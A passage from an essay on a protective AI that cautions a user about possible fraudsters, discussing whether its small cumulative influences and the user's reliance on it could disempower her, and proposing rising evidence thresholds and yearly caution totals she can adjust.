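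But small influences don't always add up. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion hardly moved anyone's views, and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, six months of altered feeds had very small effects. A protective AI could have more influence than either because it would cover more of a person's messages, possibly for years, but no experiment has run that long.

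Growing reliance on the AI isn't necessarily harmful either. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who use satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars are no less in charge of their lives. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on that judgment. By this standard, she could probably rely on the AI to remember which phone numbers belong to fraudsters without being disempowered, but not to work out whether a friend is honest.

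To account for accumulated effects, the designers would have to apply the model to a year of interventions instead of one message. They could raise *a* with each new caution about the same person or subject, so that the twentieth needs stronger evidence than the first. The AI could also show her the totals, for example that it cautioned her about 14 people this year, 11 of whom were new to her. If she thinks that is too many, she can raise the threshold for strangers without changing it for requests for money.
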